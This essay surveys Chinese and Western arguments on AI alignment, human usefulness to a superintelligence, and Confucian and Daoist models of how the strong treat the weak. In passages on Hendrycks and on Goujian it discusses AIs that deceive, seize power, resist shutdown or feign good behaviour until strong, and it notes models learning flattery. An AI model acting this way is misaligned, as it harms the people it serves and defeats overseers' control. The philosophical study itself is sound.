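An AI without malice could still kill people in the course of its work. *AI Alignment Is Impossible*, an essay in the magazine Persuasion, illustrates this with a sewer pipe that burst in Washington after repairs were delayed, partly to protect an endangered bat. Most people who read about the delay were incredulous, since these were only bats and the city needed its sewer. The essay raises the worry that a very capable AI would see humans the way those readers saw the bats. It might demolish Phoenix overnight to make room for a solar farm because it wanted the farm and did not care about the people.

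According to the essay, only inability or enough care for people could stop an AI from killing us all. Zhao relies on inability, secured through limits, switches and human control. Yet at the forum he gave a reason to expect control to fail. According to Li, he said that humans can control AI for now because they still understand both themselves and the machine, but that they will lose this advantage once some of AI's abilities far exceed ours. AI would then become a chilling "other", and nobody can know how the two kinds of subject would get along. In the Berggruen chapter, by contrast, he insisted that ability was not the danger. If greater ability can end human control, our remaining protection would be an AI that cared about people, and Zhao advises against trying to make one.

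He has a good answer to part of this, since he would ban such an AI and hopes for a mind without preferences only if the ban fails. He might add that badly installed values could be worse than none. An AI that cared nothing for people might kill them for their land, but it would have no reason to persecute heretics or keep prisoners alive to punish them. Those horrors require an interest in people and how they live. This is a strong reason to be careful about which values an AI acquires, but it does not make an AI that ignores people safe.

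Chao Liu (2023), a psychologist at Beijing Normal University, gives a different reason for not keeping human badness away from AI. In *From "Values Calibration" to "Shared Values Calibration"* he criticises people who, like Zeng, want to give AI empathy and altruism but not hatred, anger, fear and prejudice, which he thinks make up an equally large part of human emotion. He also doubts that developers can remove these with human feedback. A household AI told to fill the sugar bottle with arsenic and put it in the cupboard can refuse only if it recognises the person's harmful intent. It must also recognise that someone who asks it to put cockroach pills in a box labelled poison means well. Chao Liu thinks an AI cannot learn to recognise one kind of intention without the other, and that ill-intentioned people would soon exploit an AI that could not recognise theirs. He admits it is hard to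 say what would happen if the AI went on to learn the bad values themselves.

Zhao could accept that an AI should understand evil, since understanding a motive is different from having it. A good detective understands why people steal but does not steal. But the arsenic example counts against the mind without preferences in a way Chao Liu does not mention. An AI could know exactly why someone wanted arsenic in the sugar and still fill the bottle, unless it also preferred that nobody die.

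Chao Liu otherwise shares much of Zhao's distrust of human values. He says that an AI built around human preferences, as Stuart Russell proposes, would take in our preference for war, since there has hardly been a time in history without one. He also points out that if an AI can understand that people want their rubbish collected, it can understand that they want to control it. People have published nearly all their ideas for controlling AI on the internet. In religious stories, the creator controls humans partly because they do not know how he made them, but AI can read how we make it and how we hope to restrain it.

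He concludes that people should change their own values and openly negotiate a common set with future AI. He suggests curiosity as a shared value, and proposes measuring each person's worth by how much exploring, changing and creating they do. This proposal shows why Zhao is right to worry about an AI with a cause. An AI that valued people by their explorations and inventions would have a reason to look down on a man who spent his days contentedly with his grandchildren.

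### Whose values an AI would learn

Xu Yingjin (2025), a philosopher at Fudan University, starts from the same disagreement among people as Zhao and treats it as a problem that a better AI could solve. In *"人机对齐问题"对 DeepSeek 提出的哲学挑战* ("The Philosophical Challenge that the Human-Machine Alignment Problem Poses to DeepSeek"), he names two existing approaches after ancient Chinese dynasties. The Chinese company DeepSeek resembles the Zhou kings, who left much of the government to local lords, because it lets users run its models themselves and retrain them to suit local values. This also lets malicious users remove the safeguards. OpenAI resembles the Qin emperor, who ruled from the centre, because it decides what ChatGPT may say to everyone. Xu thinks this imposes one oversimplified set of values and suppresses cultural diversity.

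Xu wants an AI that keeps people's harmless prior beliefs and filters out harmful bias. A prior belief (前见), a concept he takes from the German philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer, is a rough classification that saves effort when we deal with something unfamiliar. It becomes a bias (偏见) when we hold on to it despite strong evidence against it. For example, an AI may expect couriers to be in a hurry, but if it sees a photograph of a courier politely handing over a parcel, it should describe the courier it sees. Xu cites a study by Zhou Kankan and colleagues in which most of the image-captioning models tested could not correct their expectations in this way.

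Xu doubts that any language model could do much better, because it learns from text without its original context and lacks the long-term memory that people use to revise their opinions. Part of his evidence is out of date, since he cites a limit of about 4,000 characters on what ChatGPT can handle at once, and current models can take in whole novels. His distinction doesn't depend on that evidence, and it answers part of Zhao's argument. Much hatred rests on false beliefs that people refuse to correct, and an AI that corrected its own false beliefs would not inherit that hatred.

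But values can conflict even when nobody holds a false belief, as one of Xu's own tests illustrates. He posed as a well-paid single woman in no hurry to marry and asked DeepSeek whether she should do as her parents wished. DeepSeek told her to put herself first. Xu objected that this was Western liberalism and left out any duty to raise children. A liberal and a Confucian could agree on every fact about this woman's life and still give her different advice. Xu's list of ideas that an AI should reject has the same problem. It includes separatism along with terrorism and xenophobia, but a person can be a separatist without ignoring any evidence. Someone has to decide that separatism belongs on the list, and Zhao asked who should decide and by which values.

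Wang Huanchao, a senior researcher at the Tencent Research Institute, believes this question has no engineering answer. He draws on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who held that ultimate values such as liberty, equality and security have no common measure, so people will always face conflicts among them. Humanity also has no elected spokesperson. A company that tells its model to be fair has already chosen between fair procedures and fair shares on everyone's behalf, which Wang calls "value ghostwriting". He would replace alignment with public deliberation, which would require companies to disclose who drafted an AI's values, who took part and how they settled conflicts. This would make the choice more legitimate, but while the deliberation continues, an AI still has to give some answer to a woman who asks about marriage.

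### Considered values and actual conduct

Most advocates of alignment would say that Zhao has mistaken their aim, which is for an AI to follow the values people hold on reflection, including those by which they condemn their own conduct, rather than to copy how people behave. Zhao's remark about religion supports this reply, because people who preach restraint of greed hold a value that opposes greed. An AI that learned this value from them and took it seriously would behave better than they do.

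Gan and Peng use game theory to define one such target, which they call natural justice. Each participant treats all similar dealings that involve any of the same people as rounds of a single game with no fixed end. He cooperates in the first round, and afterwards rewards or punishes others for what they do. If he cheated in the last round, he makes amends. Gan and Peng derive this rule in three ways: from values shared across the world's cultures, from a thought experiment in which people choose rules without knowing their own place in society, and from another about combining individual choices into a collective one. People often break the rule, so nobody could derive it by copying their behaviour. But it permits punishment, and two parties who each believe that the other cheated first could go on punishing one another for a long time, as happens in many wars.

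Eliezer Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition" moves further from how people actually behave. *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* calls it the long-standing proposal for what "human values" should mean. Roughly, an AI would act on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be, and only where those wishes agreed. Requiring agreement is meant to keep the AI from taking sides, but nobody knows how to work out what everyone would want in that case, or how much they would agree on.

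Current AI training draws on both human conduct and human ideals. *放慢AI模型訓練 人類就能倖免於難？* ("If We Slow Down AI Training, Will Humanity Be Spared?"), a September 2026 column on the Hong Kong news site HK01, describes both. When people rank a model's answers, the model also learns to flatter them, because people like to hear that they are right. This is a small-scale example of the imitation Zhao fears. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, also trains them on a written constitution that draws on Aristotle and the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, among other sources. The model criticises its own answers against this text and revises them. The column says that models trained this way are better at refusing requests when they should, though they still sometimes break the rules.

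Zhao could still reply that his objection to values was that they justify making enemies, and that values people have reflected on can do this better than values they haven't. Crusaders and revolutionaries often had a theory of why their victims deserved harm, and some had reflected on it for years, whereas thieves seldom have such a theory. An AI that aimed at our highest ideals might therefore be more dangerous to dissenters than one that had only picked up our greed.

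The best answer to Zhao is that people's considered values include some about how to treat those who reject the others. Many religious believers think their neighbours are wrong about God and also think it would be wicked to coerce them. An AI that had learned both beliefs could disagree with someone without treating him as an enemy, so Zhao is wrong that it would have to disdain everyone whose values differed from its own. Toleration must have limits, and it would set the AI against people who wanted to persecute others. Zhao could rightly call that taking sides, but an AI that refused to take sides would leave the victims to their persecutors.

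## Whether a superintelligence would have any use for humans

A superintelligence that did not care about people might still look after them if it needed them. Many factory owners have cared nothing for their workers but still paid them enough to keep them working. Much of the fear of AI is therefore a fear that people will no longer be useful.

People could become useless in at least three ways. They would be useless as workers if machines did every job better and more cheaply, useless to a superintelligence if nothing they could do helped it achieve its aims, and useless to one another if everyone went to machines for the help and company they now get from other people. One kind of uselessness doesn't imply the others. A retired grandmother does no paid work, but her grandchildren may need her badly. A superintelligence might employ nobody and still want humans around to study.

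### Lost work and lost company

Zhao does not expect unemployment to be a major problem. In the Berggruen chapter he points out that industrialisation, automation and the internet each destroyed jobs but created others, mostly in services and knowledge work, and he thinks the same may well happen with AI. He worries more about losing the experience of physical labour, which no new job would replace. He divides bodily experience into labour, dealings with other people, and entertainment. If AI takes over the first two, only entertainment is left, and life becomes monotonous. People might escape poverty but be unhappy because they had everything they needed.

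Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people to move on to harder ones. The calculator did the arithmetic, but somebody still had to decide what was worth calculating. AI could eventually do both, so this pattern may not hold.

Zhao also fears that people would no longer need one another once AI met all their needs, and there are some early signs of this. Kulveit and colleagues note that more people now describe AI models as close friends, and that AI can easily supply the patience and affection that people often can't get from others.

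But Zhao's own remarks about scarcity count against him here. He writes that power, status and prestige lose their value if everyone has them, so no technology could make them plentiful. Prestige consists of other people's good opinion, so people with every material comfort would still want something from each other. They might want each other mainly as rivals and admirers, though. A better reply is that people do not value their friends and relatives only for services, and couples rarely separate because a machine has taken over some of the housework.

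### Attempts to show that people will keep a use

Sherman Xie, a management scholar at Zhejiang University of Technology, denies that AI could make people redundant. *Artificial Intelligence will not Replace Humans but Could Destroy Them* (Xie, 2025) gives one reason from engineering and one from philosophy. The engineering reason is that an automated system needs sensors, a control centre, and actuators that carry out the control centre's instructions, and a language model is only a small part of the control centre. This argument is weaker now that developers connect such models to robots and let them operate computers.

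For the philosophical reason, Xie uses the sociologist Max Weber's distinction between instrumental rationality, which finds the means to a given end, and value rationality, which judges what is worth pursuing for its own sake. Xie thinks AI has only the instrumental kind, so it is essentially no different from a stone axe, and people will always have to supply its purposes. Its lack of value rationality also makes it dangerous, because people can use it for any purpose. Xie ends with a concentration camp survivor's letter about gas chambers "built by learned engineers", which the psychologist Haim Ginott printed in a book for teachers.

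If Xie is right that AI has no aims of its own, it could not find people useless to them. Humans would have a role in supplying its purposes, but one person could do that for a million machines, so the argument gives most people very little protection.

Wang Qian and Zhang Wei, philosophers at Dalian University of Technology, start from the title of *The Human Use of Human Beings*, a book by Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics. In Chinese, the title means that people have a use of their own. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *The “Possibility” and “Oughtness” of AI Development*, follow Marx in holding that labour is the essence of being human. They want technology to remove work that damages people's health, but they oppose removing all work. They argue that people who did nothing would lose the ability to run their own society, and might be unable to change the automated system around them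 if it began to harm justice or nature.

Wang and Zhang's main example is Cook Ding, from the *Zhuangzi*, who carves an ox so skilfully that he seems to follow the gaps in its body, and whose work is good for his own body and mind. They imagine a "smart knife" that can see every bone and joint and cuts better than he does. They object that it would be expensive to build and repair, and would pay for itself only if trucks brought cattle from everywhere to one slaughterhouse. They also ask whether a farmer who only pressed a switch would still be a farmer, and whether he would need to go to the gym.

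If the knife became cheap, the cost objection would fail, and the example would show that carving is good for Cook Ding, but not that anyone needs him to do it. He could keep carving for pleasure, as people still ride horses, and live a satisfying life without customers. Wang and Zhang explain persuasively why people should want to keep working, but they say much less about who would want that work.

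They argue that AI will always need people because it lacks the intuitive grasp of a whole situation that Chinese tradition assigns to the heart, *xin* (心). In their view, AI imitates the left side of the brain and what the psychologist Daniel Kahneman called slow thinking, which is deliberate and logical. They give the example of expert technicians who can tell by instinct why a precision machine has failed. They therefore dismiss the fear that AI might rule humans as a way of deifying AI.

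This is nearly the opposite of how today's AI works. Neural networks are especially good at quickly recognizing patterns that nobody can put into rules, which is much closer to Kahneman's fast thinking than to his slow thinking. AlphaGo Zero learned to judge Go positions that strong players assess largely by feel. A network trained on enough broken machines might well learn what the technician knows. Wang and Zhang also write that AI neither can nor should do without human participation. But if AI could not do without it, there would be no need to warn people against letting AI do so.

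Han Shuifa, a philosopher at Peking University, is optimistic about human evolution and wants people to change rather than protect the work they do now. He argues that if the earliest modern humans had reasoned like today's opponents of enhancement, they would have refused cooked food because it would alter their bodies and make some of them much cleverer than others, and refused clothes because clothes insulted the naked human form. Nobody now regrets that people adopted both. Han expects that brain implants may one day let people add to their memories and use a computer's calculating power directly.

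Han argues that pessimists assume their conclusion by supposing that AI will keep improving while people stay the same. He thinks an artificial agent with its own goals would spur human evolution by competing with people, as earlier tools have repeatedly done. But he writes that human nature would tend towards elimination if it could not change. Han thinks people will survive AI by remaking themselves, whereas Zhao blames AI on the modern belief that they may do so.

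A competitor spurs improvement only if it is not too far ahead. A club runner improves by training with someone slightly faster, but not by racing a car. Han replies in effect that AI cannot get too far ahead, because its progress comes from human ability and would stop if people stopped developing. This would no longer hold if AI systems mostly designed their own successors. Implants might not help either, if the implant did all the useful work and the person only carried it. Han also admits that nobody knows what will happen to workers who can't do the new jobs, or whether everyone could afford enhancement.

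### Who claims that a superintelligence would not need us

Xie, Wang and Zhang, and Han mostly discuss people's usefulness to the economy or to themselves. None of them argues at length that people would be useless to a superintelligence's own aims, and neither does Zhao, although his argument seems to need that claim. He calls the human ethical code useless to a super-AI, but that is a claim about the code, not about people. He also asks for nearly limitless energy so that people and the AI need not compete for it, which treats people as rivals for resources and gives them no part in helping the AI. The only dependence he discusses is that of people on AI, which he worries may become so complete that the AI's breakdown would ruin them.

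Han comes closer to the claim through his definition of an agent. He suggests that a machine whose existence depended on what humans supplied could hardly be a true agent. On this view, an AI would become an agent roughly when it stopped needing people to keep it running. Han does not discuss whether it might still find them useful for other things. He does say that artificial agents could not provide for themselves alone and would have to cooperate, but he mainly means with each other.

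The claim is much more explicit in a Western source, *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023), which argues that AIs would have reason to help humans in return for help only while humans can benefit them. People often cooperate with each other but rarely with ravens, because ravens have so little to give them. AIs far more capable than any human would likewise have little to gain from us, and might cooperate with each other and leave us out.

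Even if Hendrycks is right, it doesn't follow that we would be in danger, because people do look after some of those they do not need. Parents care for a severely disabled child who will never do anything for them in return, and people nurse old dogs. Being needed doesn't guarantee good treatment either. Sugar planters in the Caribbean needed their slaves and worked many of them to death, because it was cheaper to buy others.

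Being needed gives people leverage. Workers can strike, and soldiers can refuse to fire. Leverage matters most against someone who doesn't care about you, since someone who does will treat you decently without it. So the rule that people who aren't needed won't be cared for is roughly true between parties who have no concern for each other. Whether the rule applies to a superintelligence depends on whether the superintelligence has any concern for us.

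### Institutions that depend on people

Governments and markets have no feelings about anybody, so they are useful for studying the effects of being needed. Kulveit and colleagues argue that they serve human interests partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because they cannot run without human work. Labour has received around 60 per cent of the national income of the United States for over a century, and consumers do most of the spending there. A customer can reliably buy a cup of coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas want wages, and can afford it because he earns wages too.

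The same reasoning applies to states. Governments have needed taxpayers, soldiers and educated workers, which has often pushed them to provide schools and grant political rights. A state funded mainly by taxes on AI companies would have little reason to listen to its citizens. Ideologies have also depended on people, so those that ruined the communities that believed in them tended to disappear too. AIs would remove that limit if they could keep such ideologies going.

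In this account, people could lose control of their society to AI that has no will of its own and only does the tasks assigned to it. Firms replace workers because their competitors do, and governments give way to the firms that have grown rich by replacing them. Zhao, by contrast, thinks AI without self-awareness is never truly dangerous.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people remain comfortable, perhaps on a public income, but have less and less say in what the economy is for. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to get food and other necessities even as the world grows richer.

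People in some existing states already live comfortably without being much needed. The Gulf monarchies that live on oil and gas tax their citizens lightly and provide free schooling and health care, but let them vote on very little. This fits relative disempowerment well, but it is weaker evidence that the comfort would last. The police, officials and soldiers of these states are still human, and their rulers cannot risk making enemies of all of them, a restraint that an army of machines would remove.

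*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled while a few essential jobs still needed people, the people doing those jobs would have considerable leverage, and everyone else would depend on their solidarity.

### What trade could pay for

The economic principle of comparative advantage is one reply to the claim that a far more capable AI would have nothing to gain from us. The principle, which the economist David Ricardo made famous in 1817, is that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything, as long as they differ in what they give up to produce each thing.

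Suppose that in an hour an AI can make 1,000 chips or repair 100 pipes, and a person can make one chip or repair one pipe. The AI is far better at both jobs, but it could make ten chips in the time it takes to repair a pipe, while the person could make only one in the time they take. If the AI gives the person five chips to repair a pipe, it ends up five chips better off than if it had done the repair itself, and the person has five chips instead of one.

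Human labour could keep some value however good AI became, but that value might be very small. The AI will never pay more than ten chips for a pipe repair, so someone who repairs eight pipes a day can earn at most eighty chips. Suppose the land and energy that feed and house a person for a day could instead run the AI for eighteen minutes, in which it would make 300 chips. Anyone selling the land and energy could then ask about 300 chips for them, and the worker could not afford to stay alive despite gaining from every trade. If the same land and energy would run the AI for only four minutes, they would cost about 67 chips, and a worker who got nearly the full ten chips for each repair could just survive.

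Dealing with people also takes time. This AI can repair a pipe in thirty-six seconds, so if explaining the job to someone and checking the result would take longer, it does better to do the repair itself.

Kulveit and colleagues describe the same danger without the numbers. AIs might outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people could not afford even necessities, while the economy produced more than ever.

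People who owned land and energy would be much better off than people who had only their labour to sell, because the AI's demand would make the owners rich. But this is true only if the AI respects their ownership. The economic argument shows that an AI could gain more by trading with us than by ignoring us, but an AI that was strong enough and didn't care about us might gain even more by taking our land. The argument assumes that the AI would deal with us honestly, which is part of what Zhao doubts.

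### Whether competition would weed out care

Hendrycks has a further argument that would matter even if engineers managed to build AIs that cared about people for their own sake. He argues that natural selection can act on anything that varies, passes on its traits and spreads at different rates depending on those traits, and that AIs could meet these conditions. Companies will use many different systems and copy the ones that do best, and many generations of AI could pass in the time it takes to raise a child.

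Hendrycks imagines one firm that tells its AI not to break the law and another that tells its AI not to get caught breaking it. The second AI has more options and will usually do better, so more firms will copy it. Over time, the AIs that spread will tend to be those that deceive people, gather power and resist being switched off, traits he calls selfish. Looking after people who can give nothing back takes resources, so an AI that did it would tend to lose out to one that did not.

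This explains how the rule about the unneeded would work. The argument assumes that caring takes a lot of resources and that competition is fierce, but not that every AI is uncaring at the start. It would be much weaker for a single superintelligence with no rivals, which could keep useless humans indefinitely.

*The Selfish Machine?*, a reply by the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich, uses Peter Godfrey-Smith's idea that evolution can be more or less Darwinian. Evolution is less like the natural selection that produced wild animals when intelligent agents choose the traits they want. In his talk *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?*, Boudry suggests the domestication of animals as a better comparison. People bred dogs to be friendly and obedient, and developers can select AIs that are helpful and not aggressive. He thinks this is likely to work even in a highly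 competitive race.

In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), Boudry calls Darwinian selection a proven way of producing selfish and aggressive creatures and says that it works in machines as well as in living things. He takes it more seriously than instrumental convergence, which he thinks rests on contested assumptions about how intelligence and motivation are connected. He therefore disagrees with Hendrycks mostly about who will do the selecting.

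Boudry's comparison with domestication makes selfish AI look avoidable, provided that people choose which AIs to run, can tell which ones are well behaved, and select for good traits. Breeders get the traits they select for, and some people have bred dogs to fight. A firm that tells its AI not to get caught is also selecting for a bad trait. If AIs came to choose the next generation of AIs, people would no longer control the selection.

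### The useless tree

Hendrycks warns that we would not like AIs to treat us as we treat cows. But people slaughter cows because cows are useful. Ravens are of little use to anyone, and people mostly leave them alone.

The *Zhuangzi*, which also contains the story of Cook Ding, tells of a carpenter who walks past an enormous oak at a village shrine without stopping to look at it. He tells his astonished apprentice that the wood is worthless, since a boat made of it would sink and a coffin would soon rot, and that the tree has lived so long because no one can use it. That night the tree appears to him in a dream and says that fruit trees are miserable because they are useful, since people strip their fruit and break their branches. It says it has long tried to be useless, and that this has been very useful to it.

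None of the authors above applies this story to AI, but it is a direct counterexample to the idea that things nobody needs are in danger. A superintelligence with no use for human labour would have no reason to enslave us, while one that had a use for it might treat us as the villagers treat the fruit trees. On this view, Wang and Zhang's wish to keep people useful would be a mistake if the superintelligence was using them.

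The *Zhuangzi* also contains a story that goes against this one. Zhuangzi and his disciples pass another great tree that woodcutters have spared because it is useless. They then stay with a friend, who orders a servant to kill a goose for dinner. The servant asks whether to kill the one that can cackle or the one that can't, and the friend chooses the one that can't. The disciples ask Zhuangzi whether he would rather be useful or useless, since the tree lived and the goose died for being useless. He laughs and says he would take a position between the two, but admits that even this would not keep him entirely out of trouble.

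The goose was useless as a guard, but it was good to eat, and its owner had to feed it. The tree needed no care and stood where nobody wanted to build. Uselessness protects something only if it is also out of the way and not made of anything valuable. People take up land and use energy, so they are more like the goose than the tree, although keeping them might take only a tiny share of a superintelligence's resources.

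The oak in the carpenter's dream also had the advantage of serving as a shrine. When the apprentice asks why a tree that wants to be useless would do so, the carpenter tells him to be quiet. In some translations he goes on to say that the tree would have been safe anywhere, and in others that it might have been cut down if it had not stood at the shrine. If the second reading is right, bad timber may not have been enough to save the tree, and the villagers spared it partly because they revered it, which they could do without having any use for it.

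## Confucian, Daoist and Buddhist ideas of how the strong should regard the weak

Because the villagers could have felled the oak at any time, its safety depended on how they regarded it. Confucian, Daoist and Buddhist writers thought hard about how powerful people should regard those in their power, though they usually had rulers and parents in mind. Several contributors to the Berggruen volume that includes Zhao's chapter have applied these ideas to AI, mostly to ask how people should treat machines. But if a superintelligence became the stronger party, people would want it to apply the same ideas to them.

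### Harmony and graded love

Harmony in the Confucian sense (*he*, 和) requires difference, though the English word suggests agreement. In the *Zuozhuan*, an ancient chronicle, a duke remarks that one of his courtiers is in harmony with him. His minister Yan Ying replies that the courtier merely agrees with him. He compares harmony to a soup in which the cook balances fish and meat with vinegar, salt and plums, and says nobody would eat a soup made by adding water to water. A minister in harmony with his lord would point out what was wrong with a plan that his lord liked.

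Di Toro (2026), in *The Morally Noble Person is not a Tool*, a survey of Chinese thought on AI ethics, lists the philosopher Chenyang Li's five features of harmony: heterogeneity, tension, coordination, transformation and renewal. Yan Ying's soup has all five features. Its ingredients differ, the sour ones work against the salty ones, the cook has to coordinate them, each ingredient changes the taste of the others, and the cook must keep tasting and adjusting.

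Heterogeneity would give a superintelligence a reason to keep people even if it didn't need their labour, since a world of machines alone would lack variety, like water added to water. This matters only if the superintelligence wants harmony, and people might still not like the result, because harmony also involves transformation. Li thinks our future may well lie in merging with advanced AI rather than staying distinct from it, so by his standard a superintelligence could change people a great deal and still be in harmony with them. Tension could also be hard to keep up. Yan Ying could contradict the duke because he noticed things the duke had missed, but humans might seldom notice things a superintelligence had missed.

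Li also relies on graded love, the Confucian teaching that what we owe others depends on our relation to them. Mencius thought that a good person is affectionate to relatives, humane to people in general and careful of things, which include animals and plants. The Chinese word for this care, *ai* (爱), can mean using something sparingly as well as loving it. Li would at first place AI among things, as a companion that people should value and use prudently. The eleventh-century Confucian Zhang Zai had called all people his brothers and sisters and all things his companions. If an AI became able to make moral decisions, Li would consider promoting it to the grade of people. He thinks Kant's ethics would have to exclude such an AI or accept it as a full equal, whereas Confucians could admit it by degrees.

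If the superintelligence did the grading, however, its closest relations would presumably be its own copies and the machines it worked with, and people might come in the lowest grade. In the *Analects*, the collection of Confucius's sayings, the stables burn down while Confucius is at court. When he comes home, he asks whether anyone was hurt but does not ask about the horses. After a disaster, a superintelligence that loved by grades might likewise ask about the machines and not about the people.

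Things receive some protection. Mencius advised one king to keep fine nets out of the ponds and allow axes into the forest only in the proper season, so that there would always be more fish and timber than people could use. This is good for fish as a species, but people still eat the ones they catch. Another ruler, King Xuan of Qi, once saw a man leading an ox to slaughter, could not bear its frightened look, and told him to use a sheep instead. Mencius explained that the king had seen the ox but not the sheep. If a superintelligence placed people in this lowest grade, they could hope that it would conserve their species and show mercy to those it happened to notice.

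Li's rule for promotion offers people more than this, because it depends on the ability to make moral decisions, which people would keep however far they fell behind in intelligence. But Li also allows for differences of degree. If we may accept an AI as a moral being without treating it as our equal, a superintelligence could treat us the same way, and it would decide how much our moral abilities amounted to.

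### The large state that serves a small one

Mencius asked more of the strong when he talked about relations between states. When King Xuan asked how to deal with neighbouring countries, Mencius answered that only a humane ruler can use a large state to serve a small one, as Tang, the founder of the Shang dynasty, had served the state of Ge. Only a wise ruler, he said, can use a small state to serve a large one, as King Goujian of Yue had served Wu. He added that those who serve a smaller state delight in Heaven and will keep the whole world safe, while those who serve a larger one fear Heaven and will keep their own state safe.

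The verb for "serve" in this passage of Mencius, *shi* (事), is the usual one for a subject serving a lord or a child serving a parent. A superintelligence that was humane in this way would use its strength to serve people who could not make it do anything.

Mencius's examples are less comforting, as his account elsewhere of Tang and the state of Ge shows. The lord of Ge neglected his sacrifices and claimed he had no animals to offer, so Tang sent him oxen and sheep, which the lord ate. When the lord claimed he had no grain, Tang sent people to plough for him. The lord robbed the people bringing the ploughmen food and killed a boy who was carrying millet and meat. Tang then attacked Ge and went on to conquer one state after another. Mencius approved, because Tang was avenging a child and did not want the land. A superintelligence like Tang would treat people well until they outraged it, and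 at the Tsinghua forum both Zhao and Zeng Yi emphasized how badly people behave.

Goujian's example is worse. He served the king of Wu after losing a war to him, spent about twenty years rebuilding his strength, and then destroyed Wu. Mencius mentions him only as a wise ruler who saved a small state. But the king of Wu learned nothing from Goujian's service about what Goujian would do once he was strong, and people may learn just as little from the good behaviour of an AI that is still weaker than they are.

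### Machines with family feeling

Gan Chunsong, a Confucian philosopher who also wrote for the Berggruen volume, is horrified by the prospect of self-aware machines. He warns that we cannot predict how far conscious robots would define their own purposes, or how they would use their superior strength and intelligence to protect those purposes. Zhao has much the same fear but proposes nearly the opposite remedy. If we cannot avoid living with such machines, Gan wants them to have emotions, above all affection for family.

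Confucians see family affection as where concern for others begins, though Zhao could object that people who love their own families often fight other families. Mencius advised King Xuan to honour the old people in his own family and then extend that respect to the old people in other families, which someone who has never cared about anybody could not do.

In the Confucian family, too, a strong party looks after a weak one without ruling it. Grown children support their aged parents and owe them more than they owe anyone else, so under graded love a superintelligence that regarded humans as its parents would owe us the most. Confucius did not think support was enough. He complained that people called a son filial for feeding his parents, when they fed their dogs and horses too. Without respect, he said, there was no difference. A son who thought his parents were wrong could gently object,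 but he had to remain respectful if they ignored him. By this standard, a superintelligence that kept people fed and healthy but overrode their decisions would fail in its filial duty.

Di Toro notes that contemporary thinkers prefer to leave filial piety out of AI ethics because it depends heavily on human family ties and emotions. This is a serious difficulty. Confucius defended mourning a parent for three years by pointing out that children spend their first three years in their parents' arms. A machine would have no such care to return, and a company that built it for profit might not deserve its gratitude.

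Gan's view of learning adds to the problem. According to Di Toro, Gan thinks that people learn to be human through joys, frustrations and the bond between teacher and pupil, and that AI cannot have emotional intelligence. If he is right, nobody could give a machine the family affection he wants it to have. Di Toro has a similar doubt about Li's suggestion that AI, at least when it cares for people, should have the kind of heart Mencius described. In Chinese thought the heart belongs to a body that feels, and she asks whether a being without feeling could have empathy.

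### Leaving things alone

Daoist writers doubted that the strong should try to improve the weak. Their ideal of non-interference (*wuwei*, 无为) means acting without forcing things against their own course. In the *Zhuangzi*, a seabird lands outside the capital of Lu, and the delighted marquis receives it in the ancestral temple with wine, solemn court music and the meat of an ox, a sheep and a pig. The bird looks dazed and unhappy, will not eat or drink, and dies within three days. The narrator remarks that the marquis gave the bird what would nourish a marquis, and that nourishing it as a bird would have meant letting it roost in the forest, float on rivers and lakes, and eat small fish with its flock.

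The marquis meant well and had the resources of a state. A superintelligence that cared about people but judged their good by its own tastes could make the same mistake on a much larger scale. It might, for instance, make every decision for people because it found their way of deciding painfully slow.

Chapter 5 of the *Daodejing*, the other great Daoist classic, goes further. It begins by claiming that heaven and earth are not humane and treat all things as straw dogs, and that the sage is not humane and treats the people as straw dogs. Straw dogs were sacrificial figures that priests wrapped in embroidered cloth before the ceremony. Afterwards, passers-by trod on them and people gathering fuel burned them.

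Wang Bi, who wrote a famous commentary on the *Daodejing* in the third century AD, read the passage as praise, though it sounds like a description of a superintelligence with no interest in us. He thought that humane people do favours and try to improve others, which makes things lose what is genuine in them, while heaven and earth leave things to govern themselves.

A superintelligence that followed this ideal would not persecute people for having the wrong values, which Zhao fears a machine that has learned our values would do. It would not demolish a city for its own purposes either, since that would force things against their course. But it would not rescue anyone. A strict follower of Wang Bi might have left the seabird to starve in a hard winter. Non-interference would be most dangerous for people who had come to rely on the superintelligence, just as a seabird kept alive in the marquis's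 palace for twenty years might die if he released it.

The *Daodejing* also values love. In chapter 67 the speaker names three treasures, the first of which is *ci* (慈), the tender love that parents have for a child. But a superintelligence could adopt non-interference without also valuing *ci*.

In *Can a Machine Flow Like Dao?*, Robin Wang (2021) argues that a Daoist's ultimate question about AI would be whether it can bring humans closer to Dao, the way that all things follow. An AI would pass this test if it helped people to be at one with themselves, other people and nature, and fail if it estranged them from the natural world or annihilated them. Wang doubts that a machine could itself follow Dao, because it cannot grasp spontaneity (*ziran*, 自然) and lacks the spirit that can inhabit a human body. Her question is useful to people deciding what to build, but a superintelligence would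 have no reason to ask it unless it already cared whether people came closer to Dao.

An idea in Wang's later essay, *The Bright Machine and the Dim Human* (2026), might matter more to a superintelligence. She discusses the line "The bright Dao appears dim" from chapter 41 of the *Daodejing*, and takes the chapter to mean that what is deepest does not dazzle. A superintelligence that believed this would hesitate to rank people low for being less brilliant than itself.

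Fei Gai, who writes from the standpoint of Daoist religion, looks forward to a superintelligence. Daoist religion has many immortals with extraordinary powers, and she suggests that they may one day include a new class, "Digital Celestials". She thinks that trying to give such a being human values may be unproductive, because we know so little about how consciousness arises in people or machines. She hopes instead that it might help people transcend their human limits sooner. But unlike a Digital Celestial, many of the immortals in Daoist stories were once ordinary people, who became immortal only after long effort. They know what it is like to be human, and have some reason to sympathise with people who are still trying to become immortal.

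### Compassion, and whether it explains Chinese calm

Song Bing, who edited the English volume, proposes harmony and compassion as founding values for an age of AI. By a founding value she means an aspiration that shapes a society's rules, unlike a principle such as privacy, which regulators can turn into law. She wants values that could apply to every kind of being, perhaps including conscious machines, and that people can adapt as technology changes in unforeseen ways. Harmony would help people respect differences and learn from them. Compassion would address differences in power, since it requires those who are stronger or luckier to care for the rest. Song draws on the Buddhist ideal of the bodhisattva, who resolves to free all sentient beings from suffering rather than escape it alone.

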